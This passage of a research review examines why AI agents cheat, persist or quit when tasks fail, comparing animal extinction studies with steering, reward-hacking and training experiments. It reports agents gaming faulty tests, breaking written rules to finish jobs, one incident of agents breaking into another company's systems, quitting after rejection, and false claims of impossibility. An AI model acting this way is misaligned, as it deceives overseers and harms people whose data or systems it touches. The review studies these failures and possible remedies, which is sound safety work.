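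The comparison with random directions was worse for the theory. One random direction left cheating unchanged, but another cut it to under 1%. With the second direction, GPT-OSS wrote three times as much and solved more problems honestly. Under their preregistered rule, the researchers couldn't attribute the reduction to task badness in particular. Anything that made the model think longer before acting might have reduced cheating.

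The doses were also unnaturally large. Before a cheat, Qwen's reading rose by about 2.3% of the length of its activations, while a dose of 0.25 moves it by 25%. On the second coding task, a dose of 0.125 raised cheating by 34 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a dose of the natural size would raise cheating by about 6 points. This estimate is rough and may well be too low, since the researchers steered only one layer and the natural rise appears in many. Still, the build-up of task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

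Jhaveri and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of rejection in Gemma 3 by adding a "desperation" direction. Misbehaviour fell by 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 points for a random direction. They used small doses, so this is only weak evidence that desperation plays no part, but it does show that the large effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not hold in every model.

### Visible distress is a poor warning sign

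Some models express frustration when they fail repeatedly. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible number puzzles and other questions, rejected their answers over several turns, and had another model score each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

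The difference seems to come from the later stages of training, which turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Before those stages, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued the same conversations with similar levels of frustration. Assistant training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then used 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles to train Gemma to prefer calm answers over frustrated ones. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not drop. Gemma's internal signs of negative emotion also fell, so the training changed more than its wording.

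The researchers didn't measure cheating, and other results suggest that frustrated language is a poor indicator of it. GPT-5.2's language stayed almost entirely technical when Soligo and colleagues rejected its answers, yet GPT-5.6, a later model from the same company, cheated on most of Ozer and Nti's tasks. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" sometimes made it cheat while its reasoning remained calm and methodical. Reducing "calm" increased cheating similarly, but with outbursts in capital letters.

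Jhaveri and colleagues found that internal readings of frustration and desperation just before an opportunity to misbehave each predicted whether Gemma 3 would do so, even after adjustment for the number of rejections. A reading one standard deviation higher was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour. They also found that a judge's score of how frustrated the model's reply sounded didn't predict misbehaviour.

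Distress can also come with quitting. After repeated rejections, Gemini Flash told one user that it would no longer attempt the task or respond if the user simply called it wrong.

### Changing course without cheating

A model that detects poor progress may look for a different honest approach. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the current approach is likely to succeed. They used 300 scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player had worked out the rule, they compared the model's activations just before and just after the rewritten text satisfied it.

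On competition mathematics problems, this reading dropped when the model backtracked, for example by writing "Wait". Steering towards low value made the model backtrack more often, and steering towards high value made it persist with its current approach. The problems had no loophole, so the model changed course honestly when steered towards low value. A sense of poor progress can therefore help an agent search, at least when it has another honest approach to try.

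When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in their version of Qwen, it was almost exactly perpendicular to task badness, even though subtracting task badness also made a model persist, which suggests the two should be opposites. The rebuilt axis also did no better than chance at separating their stories of work going well from those of work going badly. Differences in how the axes were constructed may explain these results. Until this is settled, it would be unwise to treat every internal measure of poor progress as a sign that a model is about to cheat.

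### What a penalty in training might do

None of these studies varied a penalty for stalled progress on real tasks. They either exposed models to failure in a conversation, where the model could read each rejection, or altered activations directly. A training penalty normally doesn't appear in the text the model reads and affects the model only through later changes to its weights.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closest to addressing this question, because it examines what training with rewards and punishments does inside a model. The researchers trained several language models to move through a maze whose features had no emotional meaning, then extracted directions for rewarded and punished paths. The punishment direction promoted words about failure and impossibility and aligned with negative emotions. Steering models with it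 made them backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty on unrelated tasks.

The same steering effects appeared in models that had never trained on the maze, so training had used a representation of doing badly that the models already had. A penalty for stalling could similarly link stalled steps to that representation. The effects don't depend on a numerical penalty, though, since they largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples.

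Jiang and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with a different training method. After they trained models to avoid a particular word, that word had the lowest value reading among the options in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. When these models had to use the word in a programming problem, they wrote longer code with more comments, as they did when steered towards low value. If a penalty lowers the value reading of stalled steps in the same way, it might make an agent switch approaches sooner. Neither study gave the models a loophole, so neither can show whether the new approach would be honest or a cheat.

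Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that if training rewards cheats that follow a long run of failures, it could make accumulated failure more likely to lead to cheating. But in group-relative training, a penalty for stalling gives an early cheat a larger advantage than a late one, so it could teach an agent to cheat before task badness rises. A monitor that waits for the rise would then miss the cheat.

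A penalty that improves the agent's search, as the one in ALFWorld seems to have done, might reduce cheating because the agent would fail less often. To separate this effect from a change in how the agent responds to failure, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and then give both the same transcript of failed attempts and the same chance to cheat.

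## Whether findings on animals carry over to trained agents

Rats that had found food on only half their runs kept running longest after the food stopped, and rats that had been shocked on the way to food persisted best when they were shocked later. If trained agents behaved the same way, trainers could build persistence by making success unreliable or by penalizing agents on the way to it.

### What losing a reward means for an agent

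A rat that finds no reward at the end of a runway remembers its last few runs, and each run also changes its habits. In language models, these two processes are separate. Withholding reward during training can gradually change the model's weights, and therefore its habits. After training, the weights stay fixed. If the model then fails ten times in one task, only the record of failures in its context changes, and the next task starts without that record.

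Whether the findings carry over also depends on the training method. Under group-relative training that rewards only success, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Stopping the reward would therefore stop the learning and leave the old behaviour roughly as it was, whether the reward had come every time or half the time. With a penalty for stalled steps, learning would continue, but any decline in the old behaviour would come from the penalty rather than the missing reward.

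When the reward stops under PPO, the learned forecast of reward is too high at first, so training weakens the behaviour. Once the forecast has fallen to zero, it matches the lack of reward and the weakening stops. How far the behaviour has declined by then depends on whether the forecast or the policy changes faster.

### The simplest learner gets the effect backwards

Suppose a robot keeps one number, V, for the value of opening a certain drawer. After each try it moves V a tenth of the way towards the reward r that it received:

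V ← V + 0.1(r − V).

If the drawer always holds the key, V, the robot's estimate of the drawer's value, climbs to 1. If the drawer holds the key half the time, V hovers around 0.5. Once the key is removed for good, each miss multiplies V by 0.9, and the robot keeps trying until V drops below 0.1, the value of doing something else. A robot that always found the key stops after 22 misses, and one that found it half the time stops after 16. This is the reverse of the partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which animals persist longer after partial reward.

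A penalty doesn't fix this. If each miss brings a penalty of 0.1, both in training and afterwards, and stopping is worth 0, the two robots stop after 23 and 17 misses.

More elaborate learners of the same type have the same problem. Lowe and colleagues tested an actor-critic, in which one component forecasts reward and another chooses actions. The link between signal and response reached full strength under full reward and half strength under 50% reward, so it took longer to fade after full reward. Song and Fellous (2014), in *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*, got the same result from a standard model of dopamine neurons.

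### What restores it

One remedy is to give the robot a memory of recent outcomes. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* proposes that people choose whatever brought the most reward in similar past situations, and its model fitted people's choices best when "similar" meant the same last four outcomes. Suppose the robot with partial reward made 96 tries in training. About six of them came straight after four misses, and about three of those six succeeded. When the key disappears and the robot has missed four times, it finds a success rate of a half for past tries in that situation. That rate falls below 10% only after 25 more misses. The robot with full reward has no record of any try that followed a miss, so its memory gives it no reason to continue.

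In the same experiments, partial reward raised people's overall use of the rewarded behaviour when the alternative was unattractive and lowered it when the alternative was attractive. Unreliable reward might therefore reduce honest effort in an agent with an easy exit or a loophole, even if it would make an agent with neither more persistent.

A second remedy is to let the learner infer that it has entered a new situation. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) points out that standard models treat extinction as unlearning, although extinguished behaviour can quickly return. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes an alternative in which the learner stores separate values for each situation it infers, so it can conclude that "the drawer is now empty" without erasing what it knew about the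 full one. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* explains the partial reinforcement extinction effect as a shift in the learner's beliefs about which situation it is in. However, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports a form of extinction that seems to erase the original memory, which these models fail to predict.

The remaining remedy is a signal that resembles frustration or arousal. In Song and Fellous's model, unexpectedly losing a reliable reward raises the learning rate, so the learner gives up a reliable reward faster than an unreliable one. The last column of the table shows a simplified version, in which the robot multiplies its learning rate during extinction by the share of tries that succeeded in training.

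| Tries rewarded in training | V when the key disappears | Misses before stopping, fixed learning rate | Misses before stopping, scaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 22 | 22 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 20 | 26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 16 | 32 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 9 | 37 |

In the full model arousal also fades, and the result depends on the amount of training. After 30 training trials, the 50% reward produced the slowest extinction. After 100 trials, if arousal faded slowly enough, less reliable rewards always led to slower extinction. But the researchers switched arousal on when the reward stopped and set its starting level by hand. When they also let it operate during the original training, the model no longer reproduced the effect. An agent would need its own way to detect that something had changed.

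In Lowe and colleagues' model, the learned expectation of a miss restores the effect. When they disconnected that expectation, the effect reversed again. Even the complete model produced the ordinary effect only if it learned to expect misses faster than it revised the responses tied to that expectation, so a small change in learning rates can reverse the prediction.

A game-playing network whose only input is the current screen has none of these additions. A language model also takes in its transcript, so in principle it could keep track of recent outcomes or infer that a tool has broken. The "task badness" pattern that builds up in Qwen might act a little like frustration, but nobody has checked whether a history of partial success changes its effect.

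### A dropped habit that hardly came back

No known experiment has rewarded some deep reinforcement learning agents or language models every time and others only some of the time, then withdrawn the reward and compared how long they kept trying. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses a related design. Its agent learned to press a lever that gave a reward half the time, then faced 750 trials in which the lever never gave one. But the researchers varied the length of the first phase, from 100 to 2,000 trials, rather than the reliability of the reward. They also moved the larger reward to the alternative, so the agent had a good reason to switch.

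The most informative evidence on relearning comes from a computer game. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called SpireZero to play Slay the Spire 2, in which the player collects cards while fighting a series of battles. One card gave extra energy when played, and the agent took it at three of every four opportunities. Then the game's developers changed the card to work only if another card had left the fight in the same turn. As training continued, the agent took the card half as often within about 35 million decisions, and soon stopped taking it altogether.

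The researchers then restored the old rule. The adapted agent had 156 chances to take the card and never took it. With further training, it still didn't take the card for roughly 200 million decisions, and it took the card about half as often as before only after 400 to 500 million. Animals tend to relearn much faster. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes the common finding that relearning after extinction is faster than the original learning, and reproduces it in a simulated network.

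SpireZero learned only from cards it played, so once it abandoned a card, it could not discover that the rule had changed back. It began to recover when the game happened to place copies of the card in its hand. Part of the contrast with animals may come from the procedure, since an experimenter who resumes feeding a rat also puts it back in the runway, whereas nobody made SpireZero try the card.

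This was extinction of one choice among many, because the agent could still win by other means. The researchers also didn't compare a card that always worked with one that worked only sometimes. The result does show that an agent can keep avoiding something long after it has become worthwhile again.

### Taking away a bonus or a penalty

The same asymmetry appears when trainers remove a shaped reward. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) used bonuses and penalties to give small grid-world agents bad habits, then continued training without these incentives. The paper gives the habits clinical names, but they are learned policies.

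| What shaped the habit | Measure | Shaping kept | Shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for standing on a certain tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cost for each forward move | Share of actions that move forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Penalty for having a hazard in view | Choice of the risky route to a better goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
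| Shock on the short route | Choice of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |

An agent that has learned to stand still doesn't find out that walking is no longer penalized, whereas one that has learned to collect a bonus goes back for it, finds nothing and changes course. Before Prasad introduced the penalty, about 81% of the agent's actions moved it forward, so the recovery to 20% was slight. Each figure in the table averages only five runs, so a route choice of 0.20 could come from one run that recovered fully and four that didn't.

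Rewarding the avoided route didn't help, because the agents never went there to collect the reward, but penalizing the safe route worked. After Prasad gradually reduced this second penalty to zero, restoring the original environment, the agents chose the risky or short route in at least 90% of cases.

The penalty for moving is close to a per-step penalty that the agent can avoid by quitting, since it isn't penalized for standing still or turning on the spot. The result suggests that if a no-progress penalty taught an agent to quit early in training, removing the penalty later might not make the agent search again.

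No one has tested whether agents trained on sparse reward persist longer than agents whose shaped reward has been withdrawn. After nearly a billion training decisions, a version of SpireZero trained without bonuses for intermediate progress played as well as the version with them, but this comparison measured skill, not persistence. The household agents that Dupty and colleagues penalized for repetition kept searching widely in test episodes, when their weights no longer changed. The researchers didn't continue training the agents without the penalty, which might have gradually eliminated the habit.

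Sparse reward can also preserve useless repetition. Zhang notes that common methods give every action in an episode the same credit. If the robot tries one locked door twenty times and then finds the key elsewhere, all twenty tries get as much credit as finding the key. If the robot repeats such attempts in later episodes, they may look like persistence, as may wandering around on safe squares.

### Does a model need control over its rewards?

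*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applies the learned helplessness design to language models. Schulz made pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B (about 0.6 billion parameters). Both copies played a two-turn game, answering A or B on each turn. One copy usually received a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Answering B on the first turn carried a penalty of 0.2, which stood in for the effort of pressing a panel.

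During this phase the partners came to resemble the passive dogs in one respect. They avoided the cost by answering A twice in 2,369 of 4,096 plays, compared with 23 for the copies in control. Schulz then trained both copies on a new version of the game, and the copies that had been in control learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of the possible reward.

Copies that had done no reward learning learned the new game about as fast as the partners without control, while the copies with control did better than both. Lacking control therefore did little or no harm. This agrees with Maier and Seligman's revised view that what animals learn is control, but unlike these models, the dogs without control did worse than untreated dogs.

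In the first experiment, control had also changed which answers the copies practised. Schulz fixed the answers in advance in a second experiment, so that the copies in each pair differed only in whether rewards followed a particular answer. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards followed a particular answer learned a quite different task faster. The mechanism can't be the same as in the dogs, where it depends on stress and the brainstem.

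These results are about how fast a model learns, not how long it keeps trying. The copies without control also received a reward in almost 90% of plays, so their experience was closer to unearned success than to inescapable failure. The closest equivalent of a helplessness test for penalties would penalize one copy for its own stalled steps and give its partner the same penalties at the same moments. Schulz suspects that noisy graders slow later learning. If so, a detector that often mistakes genuine search for stalling could also slow it.

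*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) also uses learned helplessness as a metaphor for models that refuse tasks they could do. It doesn't vary a model's history of failure.

### Finished models that repeat or give up

A model that has finished training can look like a rat that presses harder after a missed reward. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on software tools that returned errors. The chance that a model would pick the failing call out of four candidates rose from 6% before an attempt to 54% after the call and its error message had entered the transcript.

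Gumaan then replaced the error with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The models still showed 83% of the effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. They repeated the call mainly because its text was in their context, and telling them not to repeat it didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The behaviour resembles the animal finding, but copying text doesn't involve a disappointed expectation.

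*Hell or High Water* (2025) found a related weakness in models of that year. Agents often failed to find a backup plan even when they received an error message that a function was unavailable, with an instruction to try another. Larger open models coped much better than smaller ones, so these failures may be weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

The reasons a model gives for stopping are also weak evidence of an animal-like process. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave models from eight families a choice between taking 1 point at once and waiting 20 steps for 2 points. About one run in six ended early. Models that gave up in the last six steps cited fatigue in about 20% of cases, roughly twice the overall rate, though they lost nothing by waiting. Models told to play a child mostly cited impulse, and models told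 to play an older person mostly cited costs and benefits. Both groups may have been giving the reasons their character would give.

A proper test of partial reward in a finished model would be easy to run. Researchers could take the agents that kept querying a search tool they had judged useless and give them either a tool that worked every time or one that worked half the time, then make the tool fail permanently. If the agents kept trying the unreliable tool for longer than the reliable one, they would show the effect of partial reward without any change in their weights.

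### Training on longer examples

Persistence can also come from imitation. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to copy a stronger model's work at a computer's command line. They trained a separate agent for each of four cutoffs, using the same completed examples cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each agent then attempted every task in a separate benchmark eight times.

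| Training cut-off (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after recovering from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 61 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 72 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 82 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that agents trained on the shortest examples stopped too soon and agents trained on the longest carried on too long. The first conclusion fits the rise in recoveries, since cutting examples off early removes the later parts, where the stronger model diagnoses and repairs its mistakes.

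The evidence that agents carry on too long is weaker. Successful runs averaged 10.8 steps at the 12,000-token cut-off and 12.7 at 16,000, but the two agents solved different numbers of tasks, and the mix of tasks could explain some of the difference. The 12,000-token agent also had the shortest successful runs of all four agents, so run length didn't consistently increase with the length of the examples.

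Longer examples contain more successes after failure, and Amsel and Capaldi both attributed persistence to that sequence. But the student copied the sequence without being rewarded for it, and the longer examples differed in many other ways. To test the parallel, researchers would have to keep the examples equally long and vary only how many failures came before the success.

### How the findings match up

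In the table below, "same behaviour" means that agents behave similarly to animals, but for a different or unknown reason. "Same mechanism" means that the same process can explain both the animal and agent results, at least in outline.

| Finding in animals | Closest finding in agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reward makes behaviour last longer after reward stops | No comparison of full and partial reward | Untested |
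| Behaviour declines when its reward stops | SpireZero dropped the weakened card, though it relearned far more slowly than animals do | Same behaviour |
| Responding often rises just after a missed reward | Small models became more likely to repeat a failed call, mainly by copying | Same behaviour |
| A rat too frightened to press can't learn what pressing now brings | Agents kept avoiding a route, or standing still, after the penalty had gone | Same mechanism |
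| Early control protects against later passivity | Models with control over rewards learned a later task faster | Same behaviour |
| Inescapable punishment leads to passivity | Models lost little from uncontrollable rewards, but nobody tried uncontrollable penalties | Untested |
| Success after failure builds persistence | Longer examples produced more recoveries, but also differed in other ways | Untested |
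| Shocks on the way to food build persistence | Household agents penalized for repetition searched more widely, but couldn't quit | Untested |

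## When stopping is the right response and how to make it pay

If the key isn't in the building, or is behind a door the robot isn't allowed to open, the robot's best response is to come back and report that. A trainer who treats all quitting as failure would train away this response along with the inaction that Li and Shi warn about.

### Persistence on tasks that the rules forbid

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three jobs that they could finish only by breaking a written rule. One was to shrink a record store below a size limit, when the permitted deletions didn't free enough space. Another was to release software that still lacked a manager's approval. The third was to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data the privacy policy barred the company from sharing. In every case the agent could stop, report the conflict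 and leave everything intact.

The researchers made agents persist by adding a line to the prompt telling them not to stop until the job was done. Whenever an agent tried to stop early, the software told it to keep going, up to six times. Across four models, this raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. The only commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from no violations in 48 runs to 27.1%. The agents' standard software already urged them to finish, so the rates without the added instructions were also measured under some pressure to persist.

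The researchers then kept the persistence prompt and added a scripted user who replied each time the agent finished a step or tried to stop. The table gives the results for the three open-weights models, with 144 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No user, no persistence prompt | 38.9% |
| No user, persistence prompt | 68.8% |
| User who expresses trust and hands over the job | 65.3% |
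| User who tells the agent to continue | 48.6% |
| Silent user | 47.2% |
| User who asks the reason for the last action | 41.7% |

Lee and colleagues group the silent, assenting and trusting users as quiet oversight, with an average of 53.7%, and conclude that only the questioning user brings violations back to roughly the original level. The questioning user clearly did better than the trusting one, but the gap between questioning and silence is only 5.5 points, which could easily be chance. All the runs with a user also included a pause for approval before the agent's first change, which may explain part of the drop that even a silent user produced.

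Telling the models to keep notes on the basis for each decision recovered some of the benefit without a user. It lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4% across three models, although one didn't improve.

The same persistence prompt helped on difficult problems that the agents could solve within the rules. On ten optimization problems, agents submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of runs with the prompt and 60.0% without it. Solution quality stopped improving after about four reminders. The persistence in this study came from instructions, and a no-progress penalty in training might produce a different kind of persistence. But a trainer who uses such a penalty to make agents persist should also test them on forbidden tasks.

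### Giving the agent a way to hand the task back

In the main ImpossibleBench experiments, a model that stopped because the tests were flawed still got more turns and more failure messages. Zhong and colleagues also tried a version in which a model that found an error in the task could end the run immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention. On the contradictory software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Models did slightly worse on the unaltered tasks when they had this option.

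*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested a reporting tool on eight newer models. The models worked on nine programming problems whose faulty checkers could reject a correct solution. Some runs included a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some a written policy against gaming the tests, and some both.

| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
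|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone and 26.4% when they also had the policy. With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and only two Gemini models still hacked. The agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5%, compared with 50.6%), which suggests that they weren't using reports to avoid work. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of this advice.

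An exit helps most if the agent takes it early. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, points out that many actions are irreversible, so an agent that recognizes a problem too late can't undo the damage by admitting it.

### Rewarding honest reports during training

Gomez describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems after being given evaluation tasks that were impossible as configured. In its review, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing patterns and proposed training agents with graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

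If the reward ignores honest reports, how often a trained model makes them depends largely on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught a small model to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles and then trained it with rewards for correct answers only. Across 20 runs of this second stage with different random seeds, the final models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. In one test, ten continuations from the same halfway point ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. Comparing one penalized run with one unpenalized run therefore couldn't show whether the penalty had made an agent less honest about failure.

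Feng and colleagues made the results more consistent by penalizing models for drifting from their original behaviour on failed answers. The penalty reduced accuracy in the small models, but models with seven billion parameters solved slightly more problems.

Another approach is to score an honest admission of failure above a wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a correct answer +1, an honest refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Before training, their models almost never refused, so training had hardly any refusals to reinforce. The researchers therefore created a second version of every wrong answer that kept the reasoning but ended by admitting failure and summarizing what the model had tried. The rate of futile answers fell from 65.5% to 7.0% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.6% to 1.0% in a 14-billion-parameter model, and both still solved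 the problems within their ability.

Penalizing wrong answers in this way is equivalent to rewarding honest stops. If the trainer adds 1 to each score and halves the result, a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, and the best policy for a single answer stays the same. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) lets the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, vary. An ideal model then answers only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The same fraction is the equivalent reward for stopping when a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0.

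A reward for stopping that suits a skilled agent can ruin the training of an unskilled one. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to solve mazes in which the goal was always reachable. It received 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. With a standard training method and a retreat reward of 0.1, the agent almost stopped retreating. At every retreat reward they tried from 0.3 upwards, it soon retreated every time. Early in training, retreating earned more than trying to reach the goal, and an agent that always retreats has no successes to learn from. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a related collapse when all the rewards are negative, and prevents it by adding correct solutions to the training attempts.

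Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple test for this danger. Suppose a model can either collect a reward b for a verdict that nobody checks, or attempt an answer that earns r with probability p. The attempt is worth more if pr > b. In one of their seven settings, the unchecked verdict was "I don't know" in reply to a school mathematics problem, so b was a reward for stopping. No model in any of the settings permanently gave up attempting answers when pr exceeded b at the start of training.

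This suggests starting with a small reward for stopping and raising it as the agent improves. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first gave successful attempts a large reward, then cut it relative to b. The models still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time, whereas models trained at the final setting from the start fell to 4–15% and recovered to at most 47% by the end.

Arora and colleagues instead changed what training maximizes, to

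(1 − c) log(success rate) + c log(1 − error rate),

where c is the payment for stopping. Because of the logarithms, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much in the first term as a rise from 30% to 60%. A model that almost always stops therefore still has a strong incentive to recover its rare successes.

They trained a language model this way with several reward values, using a sentence in the prompt to indicate how cautious to be. On competition mathematics, moving from the boldest setting to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct ones by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest setting, it lost at least about 15% of its correct answers.

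In Minesweeper, an agent that earned a reward of 0.5 for stopping safely, with the board unfinished but no mines hit, won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When only winning earned a reward, the agent won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Without the reward for stopping, it hit far more mines late in the game, when it had little to lose from a risky move.

### What the payment costs in patience

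In the decision model, rewarding an honest stop more than the loophole prevents cheating but shortens the search. If stopping earns a reward of 0.7, finding the key earns the robot only 0.3 more. With a penalty of 0.02 per try and a uniform prior, the robot gives up after 13 failures. The table compares this with the earlier cases and two alternatives, again assuming that the true odds are 1 in 20 per try.

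| Loophole worth | Honest stop pays | Penalty per try | Failures before giving up | What it does then | Chance of finding the key first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole | 0 | 0.02 | 48 | Stops | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.02 | 18 | Cheats | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 13 | Stops | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 38 | Stops | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.006 | 48 | Stops | 91% |

The robot gives up sooner mostly because the reward for stopping has to exceed what the loophole is worth. A reward of 0.61 would be enough to prevent cheating, and the robot would still make 18 tries. In practice, the trainer seldom knows exactly what a loophole is worth and has to set the reward somewhat higher to be safe.

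With a better check on the final result, the trainer can offer a much smaller reward for stopping. If the trainer catches the fake key 45% of the time instead of 20%, the loophole is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. A reward of 0.2 for stopping then prevents cheating, and the robot makes 38 tries.

The trainer can also restore the robot's persistence by reducing the penalty for stalling. With a penalty of 0.006 per try, the robot makes 48 tries even with a reward of 0.7 for stopping. But a penalty that small may no longer improve the search, just as the smallest penalty tried in ALFWorld made no difference.

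Group-relative training complicates this because it compares the rewards that attempts actually received, not their average rewards. Suppose that, of the four failed attempts with 5, 10, 20 and 25 stalled steps and a penalty of 0.01 per stalled step, the first now ends in an honest stop worth 0.7 and the fourth in a fake key that passes the check and earns 1. Their advantages are +0.375 and +0.475, so training reinforces both, and the cheat more strongly. Training favors the honest stop only over many groups, including those in which the trainer catches the fake.

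### Claims of impossibility that aren't true

If the trainer rewards every report that the key is missing, the robot may send one without looking. If the robot knows it has a 1 in 20 chance of success on each try, an honest search with a penalty of 0.02 per try is worth only 0.6 on average. It does better by radioing from the front door for a reward of 0.7.

Paying only for true claims avoids this. In the decision model, it also doesn't make the agent quit sooner. The robot with the beliefs from Wang and colleagues' example thinks there is a 60% chance that the key is in the building. If it is paid 0.7 for any report, it gives up after 4 failures. If it is paid the 0.7 only when the key really is missing, it gives up after 6, as it would with no payment and no loophole. It then reports honestly, even if the loophole worth 0.6 is available. Searching longer doesn't put the payment at risk,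 because the robot can still collect it afterwards if the key is missing.

This reward doesn't help on tasks that are possible but too hard for the agent. An agent that honestly stops on such a task gets no reward, so the loophole becomes attractive again. The trainer would need a separate, smaller reward for admitting failure without claiming that the task is impossible.

To reward only true claims of impossibility, the trainer has to know which tasks are impossible. The simplest way is to create them by altering solvable tasks, as ImpossibleBench does. Mixing the altered tasks with the originals would expose an agent that claims impossibility every time. The trainer also needs to reward more than one honest response. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an agent facing a faulty test could write "ABORT" and explain, or submit a correct solution that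 failed the test. Rewarding only the first response would teach agents to abandon work they could have finished.

When the trainer doesn't know the answer, the agent can supply evidence. In the logic task that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a model that judged a statement impossible to derive had to list everything that could be derived, and a program checked the list. When only verdicts with valid evidence earned a reward, models gave the honest verdict 90–99.5% of the time throughout training. The robot could similarly record every drawer it opened, which would be easy to check but would take a complete search to produce.

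However, checking evidence doesn't rule out false claims. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two models to judge whether programs were correct. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail, so calling a correct program buggy never earned one. Yet when the reward for proven bugs was high enough to make pr three times b, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, because they had generalized what they learned from the faulty programs to the correct ones. A large reward for proving tasks impossible could likewise teach an agent to call many feasible tasks impossible.

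Of the 154 reports that Gomez collected, 153 identified the real fault. But the agents that wrote them had nothing to gain from a false report, so the result may not hold once trainers start rewarding agents for reports.

### Telling hopeless runs from slow ones

If a trainer could recognize hopeless runs in time, the trainer could end them directly and would not need to reward the agent for stopping. Researchers often score predictions of failure by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run is rated more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose an agent reports 40% and 70% confidence of success in two runs that fail, and 60% and 90% in two that succeed. The failed run has the lower confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, so the AUROC is 0.75.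 Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

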